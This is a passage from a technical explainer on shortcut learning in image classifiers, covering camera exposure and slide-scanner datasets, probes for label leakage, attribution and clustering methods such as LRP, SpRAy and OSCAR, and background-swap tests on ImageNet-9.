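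Lost information does not explain most of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy under automatic exposure. DINOv2-g, a network with 1.1 billion weights, labelled 84.3% of the same photographs correctly, so most of them still contained enough information to identify the class. It averaged 79.6% at the manual settings, so lost information could explain more of the drop there, and Baek and colleagues report that some of the photographs had lost essential visual features. They also found that ResNet-50's best settings sometimes produced pale pictures that people struggled to make out, while some pictures from its worst settings were easier for people.

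The comparison between networks does not show whether ResNet-50 was using shortcuts. The researchers started from the same pictures at every setting, so the scenes did not change. But a longer exposure lightens the object and the background together, so a network that relies on either one could fail. The researchers also did not sort the pictures by how well the background predicted the class.

### Printed pictures and a choice of settings

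In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six arrangements of lamps, because screens emit their own light and most objects do not. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, contains 192,000 photographs and was much harder for classifiers than the photographs of a screen. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g scored 17.6% and 62.8% respectively, while their averages over the manual settings were 12.0% and 35.3%. Automatic exposure beat the average manual setting here, so its poor results with the screen do not hold for every scene.

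Baek, Han and colleagues also calculated how accurate ResNet-50 would be if someone could choose the best of the 27 manual settings for each picture. It would score 92.4% on ImageNet-ES, more than the 86.0% they measured on the original pictures. This overstates what a camera could achieve, because it counts a picture as correct if the network names it correctly at any setting, and choosing that setting requires knowing the correct label. A more realistic method takes photographs at every setting and keeps the one about which the network is most confident, without using the correct label. With this method, ResNet-50 scored 78.6% on ImageNet-ES and 43.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

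These gains show that the network can often classify a scene correctly at a different exposure, but not why the automatic exposure failed. A better exposure can help by restoring clipped detail, bringing pixel values closer to those of the training pictures, or returning a background cue to its usual brightness.

### Training on real and simulated settings

Baek, Park and colleagues replaced half of ResNet-50's fine-tuning pictures with photographs taken at varied camera settings, from the validation half of ImageNet-ES. Accuracy on the test photographs, averaged over the manual settings, rose from 49.6% to 55.8%. The test photographs had not changed, so the recovered part of the loss cannot have come from information destroyed in them. Adding strong digital alterations to the training pictures instead raised accuracy on digitally corrupted pictures from 51.0% to 57.4%, but did not help on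 the camera photographs, where accuracy was 49.1%.

In 2026, Kim, Baek and Kim published a simulated successor, *ImageNet-sES*. They trained a separate image converter for each of 128 combinations of lighting and camera settings, using 200 original pictures and the matching photographs. The converters, a type called CycleGAN, learn to give a picture the look of another collection. A second converter turns the result back into the original, which discourages changes to the picture's content. They then applied the converters to 800 new pictures, producing 102,400 simulated photographs.

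Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50 with each kind of picture and tested it on real photographs at settings absent from training.

| Fine-tuning pictures | Original pictures | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.8% | 49.63% |
| Half simulated photographs | 85.8% | 54.68% |
| Half real photographs | 85.7% | 55.46% |

On the printed pictures, accuracy was 12.32% without training on simulated or real photographs, 16.00% with simulated ones and 17.63% with real ones. The simulation used converters trained for that dataset. It was therefore a good substitute for real photographs on ImageNet-ES and a weaker one under more varied lighting. Kim and colleagues report that the simulation sometimes changes a picture too little or adds false colours, and it doesn't model the camera's processing of raw sensor values. They used the simulated pictures for training and did not report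 accuracy on them for each setting, so the results don't show whether a simulated test would predict a real failure.

The five or six points recovered on ImageNet-ES are a small part of the gap of more than 30 points between the original pictures and the camera photographs. The improvement is consistent with unfamiliar pixel statistics causing the drop, since the network saw a wider range of pixel values in training. It is also consistent with a background shortcut, since varied exposures make a background's absolute brightness a less reliable cue during training, and the network may have relied on it less.

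### The same tissue on five scanners

Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset*, scanned the same 44 skin tumour samples from dogs on five slide scanners. They trained one network on each scanner's images to segment them, which means marking every pixel as tumour, other tissue or empty background. They used 30 samples for training, five for choosing the model and nine for testing. They measured performance by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the network's marking and the correct marking, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, and averaged this score over the three classes.

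Each network scored between 0.82 and 0.86 on images from the scanner it was trained on, so every scanner preserved the information the task requires, including the Aperio GT 450, whose images had much lower contrast than the others. The large losses on images from other scanners must therefore come from what the networks learned. The networks trained on two of the scanners lost at most 0.08 and 0.12, but the network trained on the Pannoramic 1000 lost up to 0.38.

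That network misclassified many background areas in the other scanners' images as tissue. To save time, the Pannoramic 1000 scans only a box around the tissue. It stores everything outside the box as pure white, with all three colour values at 255, which removes dust and other marks. Wilm and colleagues suspect that the network learned to detect high pixel values rather than the appearance of empty glass.

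This is the strongest sign of a brightness shortcut among these device comparisons. The Pannoramic 1000 and Aperio CS2 produced images with similar tissue colour and contrast, yet the network trained on the CS2 lost far less performance on other scanners than the one trained on the Pannoramic 1000. Unfamiliar tissue colour or contrast therefore can't easily explain the difference. The researchers did not measure the background pixels, where the scanners' processing differed.

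The exact rule the network learned is unknown. Wilm and colleagues randomly changed the lighting and contrast of the training images, which can alter the pixel value 255 but leaves a white area uniform. The network may therefore have learned to detect uniformity rather than brightness. The scanner also leaves the background inside the box unaltered, so the training images may have included some natural background. Painting the other scanners' empty areas white would show whether the loss disappears, but the researchers do not report such a test.

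Background was also one of the labels in this task. The network did not have to infer a tumour from the brightness around it, so the result does not show that a classifier would.

### Other scanner comparisons

Studies that scan different tissue on each device report larger losses, but these are harder to interpret. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) reports results for networks that search breast cancer images for dividing cells. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.683 on images from the scanner they were trained on and 0.325 on images from a different one. The 200 cases were divided among four scanners, so differences between patients may have contributed to the drop.

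Image classifiers can also fail on a new scanner when the tissue is the same. Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, trained networks to grade abnormal cell nuclei in breast tissue imaged on one scanner, then tested them on images of the same tissue from that scanner and another. With colour images, the average F1 score of VGG19, a convolutional network, fell from 0.53 on the first scanner to 0.30 on the second. With a simple greyscale conversion, it rose from 0.34 to 0.40. Colour therefore seems to have caused part of the loss, but the test had only 120 images and the greyscale network was already weak on the first scanner. The experiment had no network trained on the second scanner, so it also can't rule out that the second scanner's images had lost information needed for grading.

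The loss of accuracy also varies between networks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* compared classifiers built on several large pretrained networks, using the same cases of sarcoma and similar conditions on three scanners. When the training and test slides came from different scanners, accuracy fell noticeably with four of these networks but remained high with two others, TITAN and UNI-v2. A tumour segmentation network in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* scored between 82.9% and 84.6% on an overlap measure across five scanners, so a change of scanner does not always cause a large loss.

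The direction of the errors can suggest their cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause is a background shortcut. In *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading*, a system for grading prostate cancer tended to overdiagnose slides scanned on two scanners that produced darker images and underdiagnose the same slides scanned on one that produced lighter images. This suggests that the system used darkness as a sign of cancer. But cell nuclei are among the darkest parts of stained tissue, and pathologists use them as evidence, so the system may have relied on the right part of the image but misinterpreted its brightness.

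## Searching data and models for shortcuts nobody has named

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on background brightness can group the test images by it and compare accuracy across the groups. A developer with no particular shortcut in mind has to search for one. The images are the easiest place to start, since measuring them doesn't require a finished classifier.

### Predicting the label without the object

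A probe is a simple model that tries to predict the label from a part or property of the image that should contain little evidence of the object. To probe a collection of aircraft photographs, a developer reduces each photograph to its mean brightness, fits a small classifier to that number on the training images, and measures its accuracy on the test images. The developer then repeats this using only a thin strip around the border of each photograph, and again with a grey patch over the aircraft.

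Developers need to compare each score with chance, the accuracy a model can reach without looking at the image. With two equally common classes chance is 50%, but if 80% of the lesions in a skin cancer collection are benign, a model that always answers "benign" scores 80%. On 400 test photographs split evenly between two classes, a model that guesses scores between about 45% and 55% in 95% of trials. As an invented example, suppose mean brightness predicts the aircraft correctly in 71% of these photographs, the border in 83%, and the picture with the aircraft covered in 88%. All three scores are far above the range for guessing. A developer who tries twenty probes that carry no information about the class should still expect about one to score just outside that range by luck.

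A probe can miss a cue. If helicopters appear against very bright or very dark backgrounds and airliners against backgrounds of medium brightness, no single brightness threshold separates them, but a small decision tree would. Mean brightness also includes the object, so the probe can succeed because one type of aircraft is paler, even when the backgrounds are all alike.

The shape of a cover placed over the object can leak the label. Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, measured this kind of leak in small photographs of ten classes. They deleted the pixels that stood out most from each picture's average colour, then gave a simple classifier only the positions of the deleted pixels. It identified the class correctly in 28% to 35% of pictures, compared with 10% to 11% when they deleted pixels at random. A rectangle hides an aircraft's outline but not its size or position. Using the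 same large rectangle in every photograph hides all three, but it also covers more background.

### Predicting the camera

A brightness probe tests one property, while a device probe tests whether anything in the image identifies the camera or scanner. The developer trains a network to predict which device produced each image, then checks how the devices are distributed across the labels. A shortcut is available if the network can identify the device and the device predicts the label.

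Comparing the device probe's accuracy with chance can mislead when device and label are linked. If one camera took 90% of the helicopters and another took 90% of the airliners, a network that can only tell helicopters from airliners will still identify the right camera 90% of the time. To avoid this, the developer can train and test the device probe separately within each class.

For *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020), Jackson, Bonner and colleagues built a collection of photographs in which camera and label were unrelated. They gathered 3,090 photographs of the undersides of shampoo bottles from two manufacturers, whose batch codes differed only in subtle traces left by the printer. Four people took the photographs with five makes of phone, in one room under controlled lighting. Each person photographed equal numbers of bottles from each manufacturer with each phone.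 Camera and label became related only when the researchers left out some combinations of the two.

For the classification task, they trained networks to identify the manufacturer using three versions of the training set. In the balanced version, all five phones supplied images of both manufacturers. The two-phone version was also balanced but used only two of the phones. In the tied version, one pair of phones supplied all the images of one manufacturer, and a different pair supplied all the images of the other. The test images were the same for all three versions, and phone and manufacturer were unrelated in them. The table shows accuracy on these test images for the balanced and tied versions, along with the accuracy of networks trained to identify the phone. Chance is 20% for phones and 50% for manufacturers.

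| Network | Phone, original images | Phone, colour and contrast randomised | Phone, 32 × 32 patches | Manufacturer, balanced phones | Manufacturer, tied phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 66.5% | 97.4% | 50.5% |
| ResNet101 | 91.3% | 99.5% | 68.1% | 96.9% | 50.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 51.8% |
| AlexNet | 94.5% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 92.9% | 57.3% |
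| VGG16 | 97.4% | 88.3% | 87.2% | 97.9% | 55.6% |

Three of the networks still recognised the phone in more than 99% of test images after training with random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness. AlexNet and VGG16 did worse, probably because they work on images shrunk from 1,024 to 224 pixels across, which removes fine detail. Jackson and colleagues got roughly the same results with greyscale images. A developer who randomises contrast to remove a brightness cue may therefore leave another cue from the same camera in place.

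Small patches were often enough to identify the phone, even patches with nothing visible in them, which suggests a faint texture spread over the whole image. Jackson and colleagues suggest, by elimination, that the texture comes from the phones' own processing, such as sharpening and compression, though they don't regard this as settled. It is probably not the noise pattern of an individual sensor, since networks trained on the left halves of the images also recognised the phones from the right halves. Recognition of both the phone and the manufacturer fell close to chance when the images were reduced to pure black and white, which removed texture and colour and also destroyed the traces of the printer that had revealed the manufacturer.

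The experiment also shows that a cue can be available without a model using it. The phones were almost perfectly recognisable, yet the ResNet34 trained on balanced phones classified the manufacturer correctly in 97.4% of test images. In the two-phone version, a ResNet34 scored 95.7% and did well on the three phones missing from its training images. The network trained on tied phones instead predicted one manufacturer for every image from the first pair of phones and the other for nearly every image from the second pair, whatever the bottle. On the fifth phone, which was missing from its training images, its predictions appeared random. A probe could have identified the phone in all three cases, but only the last network used the shortcut.

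### Contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 X-rays

Contrast is hard to probe in medical images because disease also changes it. A network that predicts COVID-19 from a whole X-ray could be using cloudy lungs or the hospital's contrast settings. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues dealt with this by training their probes on images without any disease.

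The researchers took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, divided them at random into two halves, and altered the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could only learn contrast. They trained a second set of networks in the same way on sharpness. Before using these networks as probes, they tested them on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a group of hospitals in the United States that had collected COVID-19 and control images over the same months. The probes should not separate patients from controls on the original images, and their AUC was between 0.47 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, the AUC was 1.00 or 0.00, depending on which class they altered. An AUC near 0 shows separation as strong as one near 1, but in the opposite direction.

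| Collection | Contrast probe, AUC | Sharpness probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.53 | 0.45 |

COVIDx, a public collection released by an open-source project, stands out because a probe trained without any COVID-19 patients could separate its patients from its controls by contrast alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the other three collections as free of these shortcuts. That is slightly too strong, because the 95% interval for contrast in the Spanish collection is 0.55 to 0.57, but the differences are small.

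They also trained a COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx. Its AUC was 1.00 on COVIDx test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on images from the same hospitals and 0.75 to 0.79 on images from elsewhere. These results are what we would expect if the COVIDx classifier relied on contrast or sharpness, but they don't prove that it did. The two classes in COVIDx may differ in other ways, such as the markers that hospitals place on their X-rays. The researchers also did not test whether changing the contrast of the test images changed the classifier's answers.

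### Scoring attributes by relation and visibility

Many image collections come with records of who or what was in each image, when someone took it and with which machine. G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) present in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, uses such records to rank possible shortcuts. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image. A model may use an attribute that scores high on both as a shortcut.

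Invented aircraft examples show why both scores matter. One measure of utility is mutual information, which is how much learning the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits. With two equally common classes, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If one camera took 90% of the helicopter pictures and 10% of the airliner pictures, and another took the rest, knowing the camera would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its utility would be 0.53. The photographer's name could have a utility of 1 if one person photographed all the helicopters and none of the airliners. But if the photographers shared the same equipment and habits, no network could tell from a picture who took it, and the name would be harmless. The time of day might be obvious from the light but unrelated to the type of aircraft.

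Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to skin lesion images, the text of health records and intensive care data. The method produces hypotheses about which attributes need further investigation. It can only score recorded attributes, so background brightness would need to be measured first, and the method would not have scored the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs because nobody had recorded them.

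### How an attribution map divides up a score

Whether a particular classifier uses an available cue is a question about the classifier. Attribution maps are the most common tool for answering it, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one way of making them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out its steps. LRP starts from the network's score for a class and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues down to the pixels. If unit i contributes z_ij to unit j, and unit j holds relevance R_j, then unit i receives

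R_ij = R_j × z_ij / (sum of all contributions to unit j),

and its own relevance is the total it receives from every unit it feeds.

In an invented network, two units contribute 3 and 1 to a "helicopter" score of 4. The sky pixels contribute 2 to the first unit and the rotor pixels contribute 4, so the sky receives 3 × 2/6 = 1 of that unit's share of the score and the rotor receives 2. The sky contributes 3 to the second unit and the rotor contributes 1, so the sky receives 0.75 and the rotor 0.25. The totals are 1.75 for the sky and 2.25 for the rotor, which add up to 4. A picture of these values would show that the network uses both, but the rotor slightly more.

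Different methods give different maps, and some rank the pixels badly. A deletion test checks the ranking by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring accuracy again. Tongloy and Jomtarak ran one on a simulated optical classifier that was 73.0% accurate. When they set the top 5% of pixels to the picture's average colour, accuracy fell to 8.7% with their own maps and to 9.3% with occlusion, which scores each pixel by the effect of deleting it alone. With the plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how much a small change in it changes the output, accuracy fell only to 65.0%. Deleting random pixels left it at 70.6%.

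### Clustering thousands of maps

Looking at maps one by one is slow, and a map may show no shortcut only because its image doesn't contain the cue. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar maps automatically, so a person only has to examine a few groups.

It begins by computing a map for every image, usually at reduced size. It then measures how similar each pair of maps is, with a formula such as

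s = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. With σ = 1, maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61 and maps at a distance of 3 have one of 0.01. SpRAy commonly keeps only each map's nearest neighbours and sets the other similarities to zero. This gives a network of links in which maps that show the same strategy should be closely connected.

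To find the groups, SpRAy arranges the similarities in a matrix S and computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds the sum of each row of S on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a few coordinates. If the images form two groups with no links between them, two eigenvalues are zero, and their eigenvectors give all the images in a group the same coordinates. If the groups are weakly linked, the coordinates within each group are nearly the same. An ordinary clustering method can then separate the groups, and a person looks at examples from each cluster to work out what its images have in common.

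Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red while all the remaining digits were white. The maps formed two distinct clusters, one in which the network had recognised the zero by its colour and one in which it had used the shape. SpRAy had no information about the colouring, so the method can in principle find a cue that nobody has named. A person still has to look at a cluster and judge whether it is a shortcut.

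### The dark row above the leopards

Tongloy and Jomtarak used maps to find a brightness shortcut, though they were not looking for one. They had designed simulated image classifiers for quantum circuits and for lenses. These classifiers are linear in their encoded input up to the final measurement, so the measured probability of a class, minus the probability expected by chance, is exactly the sum of contributions from the parts of that input. The test set contained 300 photographs, 30 for each of ten kinds of object, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

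In one quantum model, the evidence for "leopard" lay along the top edge of the picture, where the leopard photographs had a dark line. Their top row had an average brightness of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 in the top row of the other classes. For the typical leopard, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel-wide border that covers 23% of the picture.

The researchers then blanked this whole border, not just the top row, by setting it to each picture's average colour. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%, or about 45 fewer correct out of 300 pictures, and only 3 of the 30 leopards (10%) were still classified correctly. The researchers do not give the leopard accuracy before blanking, but leopards can account for at most 27 of the 45, so the other classes must have lost about 18 or more. Some of those pictures may also have depended on cues at the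 border, or the blank frame may have caused errors simply because it was unfamiliar.

Tongloy and Jomtarak removed the line by trimming 4% from every side. After they retrained with random cropping added, the border held 17% of the leopards' evidence, less than its share of the area, and the evidence had moved to the body and legs. One run of this design on trimmed pictures scored 63.7%. Tongloy and Jomtarak had chosen the trim after looking at test pictures, so they treat their later accuracy figures as exploratory. The line was also in the training pictures, where the top row averaged 54 for leopards and 168 for the other classes. A border probe on the training data would probably have found it before anyone trained a classifier.

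This classifier was fairly weak, and a small convolutional network scored 85.4% on the trimmed pictures. The case shows that maps can expose a narrow, fixed strip, about the easiest kind of brightness cue to locate. Other cues remained after the trim, such as the white studio backgrounds behind motorbikes and the water around sailing boats.

### Comparing the maps of three models

A map of the image regions that a single classifier relies on doesn't show whether a highlighted region is evidence or a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, which compares the classifier under test with two others. One predicts the same label but was trained on data in which a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, is balanced across the labels. The other predicts the attribute itself. If the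 tested classifier uses the attribute as a shortcut, it should rely on the same regions as the classifier that predicts the attribute.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks them by average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over all test images. This gives one list of ranks per model. The tested classifier and the attribute model may agree simply because both look at the middle of the picture, so OSCAR also computes a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the balanced model explains. If the lists correlate at r_TA for the tested and attribute models, r_TB for the tested and balanced models, and r_AB for the attribute and balanced models, the partial correlation is

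(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

For example, with r_TB = 0.6 and r_AB = 0.5, a correlation of 0.7 between the tested and attribute models gives a partial correlation of 0.58, while a correlation of 0.3 gives zero. Achara and colleagues concluded from experiments on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans that the measure rises with the strength of the link between attribute and label, and can distinguish localised cues from diffuse ones.

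Taking the median over a whole collection can hide a cue whose position varies between images. If the bright sky is on the left in half the photographs and on the right in the rest, neither side stands out in the combined ranking. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the comparison for each image and clusters the results. In each of five collections, including Waterbirds and Camelyon17, the paper reports several recurring patterns with different error rates. An auditor could use these patterns to find the images most likely to be misclassified.

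These maps are easy to misread. A region scores high when the tested and attribute models both give it more weight than the balanced model would predict, but also when both give it less, so a highlighted patch of sky may be one that both models underweight. Both methods also require a model of the attribute, so a developer has to choose which possible shortcut to test before making the comparison. The developer could use the camera as the attribute, or background brightness split into bright and dark, but could not use either method to discover that brightness was the problem.

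### Cues that have no location

Overall brightness is a property of the whole picture, so no region of a saliency map corresponds to it. For example, an invented classifier answers "helicopter" whenever the mean brightness of a picture, from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5. Every pixel has the same weight, so a map that multiplies each pixel's value by its weight, as one common method does, is just a copy of the picture. If a white helicopter of brightness 0.9 fills a quarter of the frame, in front of a hillside of brightness 0.4, the mean is 0.525 and the classifier answers "helicopter". The map scores each helicopter pixel more than twice as high as each hillside pixel, so an observer would conclude that the classifier had found the aircraft, even though it would give the same answer for a white van of the same size and brightness.

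This resembles the clean-looking maps of the X-ray network that failed on another manufacturer's machine. Even an exact map can leave out evidence that a model uses. Tongloy and Jomtarak's classifiers store each picture's average colour balance separately from its pixels. In their quantum model, the colour balance typically supplied 31% of the evidence for the correct class, but the pixel maps leave it out because it doesn't belong to any pixel.

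In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the more general claim that explanations reveal unknown shortcuts. They planted cues in image collections, trained networks that demonstrably relied on them, and examined three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, measures of sensitivity to a concept, and rankings of the most influential training images. None was effective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. An attribution map that highlights no shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the network has none. The maps also sometimes pointed to a planted cue in networks that did not use it, so any shortcut they suggest needs a follow-up test.

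There are ways to look for a cue that has no specific location in the image. Delzer and Bender point out that SpRAy can use attributions from a deeper layer of the network instead of the pixels. Units in deeper layers tend to respond to separate concepts, so a colour cast and a background texture that overlap in every pixel may still be separate there. But a person can no longer see what these attributions refer to and has to infer it from the images in each cluster.

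Another approach is to search for a small change to the image that reverses the classifier's prediction. Jackson and colleagues did this with two of their bottle classifiers. For the network trained on balanced phones, the changes were concentrated around the batch code and other visible features of the bottle. For the one trained on tied phones, they formed pink and green bands in flat, empty areas, which an observer could recognise as suspicious without knowing about the phones. Such changes often look like meaningless noise. Counterfactual methods try to avoid this by allowing only realistic changes, such as making a face smile. If a smile detector's prediction changes when a watermark gets bolder but the mouth stays the same, the detector has probably learned to use the watermark.

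### When conflicting images are scarce

Delzer and Bender tested how well this search works under the conditions that make shortcuts most likely. In one of their five collections, the possible shortcut is background brightness. Each picture shows a small red square that the model must classify as dark or bright, and the brightness of the background usually matches one of the classes. The possible shortcuts in the other four are a watermark on photographs of faces, the sex of the person when the task is to recognise blond hair, the hospital's colouring of tissue images, and the size of ovarian follicles.

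For every collection except the follicles, they limited the data to 800 training and 200 validation images and made one version in which the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time. That left 8 training and 2 validation images in each of the two groups where the cue conflicted with the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on each collection and used SpRAy to sort the images into groups, as a developer without group labels would have to do.

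SpRAy struggled with complex cues and with groups this small. A watermark sits in one corner, so the maps look alike when the network uses it. A person's sex shows in varying combinations of hair, beard, eyebrows and chin, so the maps do not form clear clusters. The eight images among hundreds that would reveal the shortcut may also not form a cluster.

Having so few conflicting images also makes it hard to choose between models. With two validation images in a group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one model is right on 80% of conflicting images and another on 60%. On the four conflicting validation images, the worse model scores higher about 15% of the time and ties another 25%, so about two times in five these images would give a developer no reason to prefer the better model. Each setting the developer tries adds another chance of being misled, both in the original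 training and in methods for removing the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender compared five such methods. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. With eight images in the smallest group, a balanced set drawn from the training images contains only 32. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate a direction inside the network for the cue. If the cue is either present or absent, this direction can be the average activation of images with the cue minus the average of those without it, computed within one class so that the object doesn't affect it. P-ClArC removes the part of each image's activations that lies along this direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the direction. If SpRAy groups images incorrectly, the direction is wrong too, and the correction may remove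 useful evidence.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters each training image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the object itself has changed class. If only the background has changed, the altered image keeps its old label and joins the training set as a new conflicting image. CFKD can therefore work even when the original training set contains no conflicting images.

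The methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistent. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be valuable. Instead of group labels, CFKD relies on a teacher, either a human expert or a model without the shortcut, that has to recognise the object correctly in every altered picture.

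## Testing a model by removing or swapping the background

To test whether a classifier uses the background, researchers can change the background, leave the object unchanged, and check whether the prediction changes. This is more direct than searching the data, which can show that a background cue is available, or using an attribution map, which can suggest which regions influenced a prediction.

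### Why changing the background shows use

A classifier that recognises helicopters against the sky but not on tarmac may be using the sky, or parked helicopters may be harder to recognise. Collecting more photographs of both kinds won't show which explanation is right, because the background still changes with everything else.

Suppose we replace the sky in a photograph of a flying helicopter with tarmac and leave every pixel of the helicopter unchanged. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer for the same pixels, so if its answer changes from "helicopter" to "airliner", the new background must have caused the change. Researchers call a deliberate edit like this an intervention. Repeating it on many photographs shows how often the background determines the answer.

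One swap does not show whether the model responded to the new background's brightness, colour or texture, or to a visible seam around the pasted helicopter. The developer therefore needs several edited versions of each photograph.

### Building the test images

The developer first segments the object, which gives a mask M that is 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else. If x is the photograph and b is a new background of the same size, the edited picture is

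x' = M × x + (1 − M) × b.

| Version | Background | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Starting point |
| Removed | Flat grey | Measures recognition of the object alone |
| Same class | From another photograph of the same class | Keeps the cue but adds the effects of editing |
| Random | From a photograph of a randomly drawn class | Breaks the link between background and label |
| Brightness shift | The photograph's own, made lighter or darker | Tests brightness separately from content |

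The replacement backgrounds come from other photographs, and the developer first has to remove the objects from those photographs. Otherwise the new image may contain a second aircraft.

For the brightness version, the developer shifts all the background pixels by the same amount and leaves the object unchanged. Subtracting 130 from a sky that averages 210 gives it the typical brightness of tarmac, 80, while the clouds keep their shapes. But a helicopter with pixel values around 60 is harder to see against 80 than against 210. To help rule out poor visibility as the explanation for an error, the developer can also lighten the tarmac behind a dark airliner, which makes the airliner easier to see. If the classifier then labels it "helicopter", it is probably using the brightness of the background.

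The developer then runs the classifier on every version without retraining it.

### Computing the background gap

The background gap is a model's accuracy on images with backgrounds typical of the correct class minus its accuracy on images with backgrounds drawn at random. In a hypothetical test, a developer places each of 400 aircraft on two backgrounds, one typical of aircraft and one drawn at random.

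| | Right on random background | Wrong on random background |
|---|---|---|
| Right on same-class background | 290 | 70 |
| Wrong on same-class background | 14 | 26 |

Accuracy is 90% on same-class backgrounds and 76% on random ones, so the gap is 14 percentage points. Because each object appears in both versions, only the objects with different results affect the gap. If B of n objects are right only on the same-class background and C only on the random one, the gap is (B − C)/n and its 95% margin is about

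1.96 × √(B + C − (B − C)²/n) / n.

Here the margin is 4.3 points, so the gap is plausibly anywhere from 9.7 to 18.3 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated sets of pictures would give a wider margin of 5.1 points. If the developer places each aircraft on ten backgrounds, the 4,000 pictures are not independent tests. One remedy is to draw aircraft at random with replacement, keeping all the pictures of each one together, recompute the gap many times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the range.

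The gap also depends on the number of classes, because a random background sometimes comes from the correct class. With k equally common classes, the gap is (1 − 1/k) times the difference in accuracy between backgrounds from the correct class and backgrounds from other classes. The gap is half that difference with two classes and eight ninths of it with nine.

The accuracy gap between two versions can understate how many results change, because some changes cancel out. In the example, 84 aircraft (21%) have different results in the two versions, although accuracy differs by only 14 points. Some results would also change between two same-class backgrounds, so a second same-class version is useful for comparison.

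A background can also influence a classifier without changing its answer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure this influence as the predicted class's score on the original picture minus its score after the cue is removed. They discard pairs of pictures in which removal failed, altered other content or left conspicuous traces, which is a sensible check for any swap test. They also discard pairs in which the score changed too little. This suits their aim of tracing a cue's effect through the network, but in a swap test it would exaggerate how often the classifier uses the background.

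### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the background gap in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. ImageNet-9, the resulting dataset, has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. ImageNet supplies rectangles around many of its objects, and the researchers used an algorithm called GrabCut to find the object's outline within each rectangle.

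They then made seven edited versions of the images. The table gives the accuracy on each version of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the original images and the other on images with random backgrounds. Random guessing gives 11.1%.

| Test images | Trained on originals | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Background from the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
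| Background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Background always from the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Object's exact shape blacked out | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Rectangle filled with copies of the background | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The background gap is 20.2 points for the network trained on original images and −0.2 points for the one trained on random backgrounds. The second result is a useful check on the test, because random backgrounds carry no information about the label and a network trained on them should not rely on the background. That network scored nearly 13 points lower than the first on the original images, which shows how much the background had helped there.

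Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on background-only images. These networks classified the original images correctly about 40–50% of the time, far above chance. Their accuracy measures how much information about the class the dataset's backgrounds contain, whereas the background gap measures how much of it a network uses when the object is also visible.

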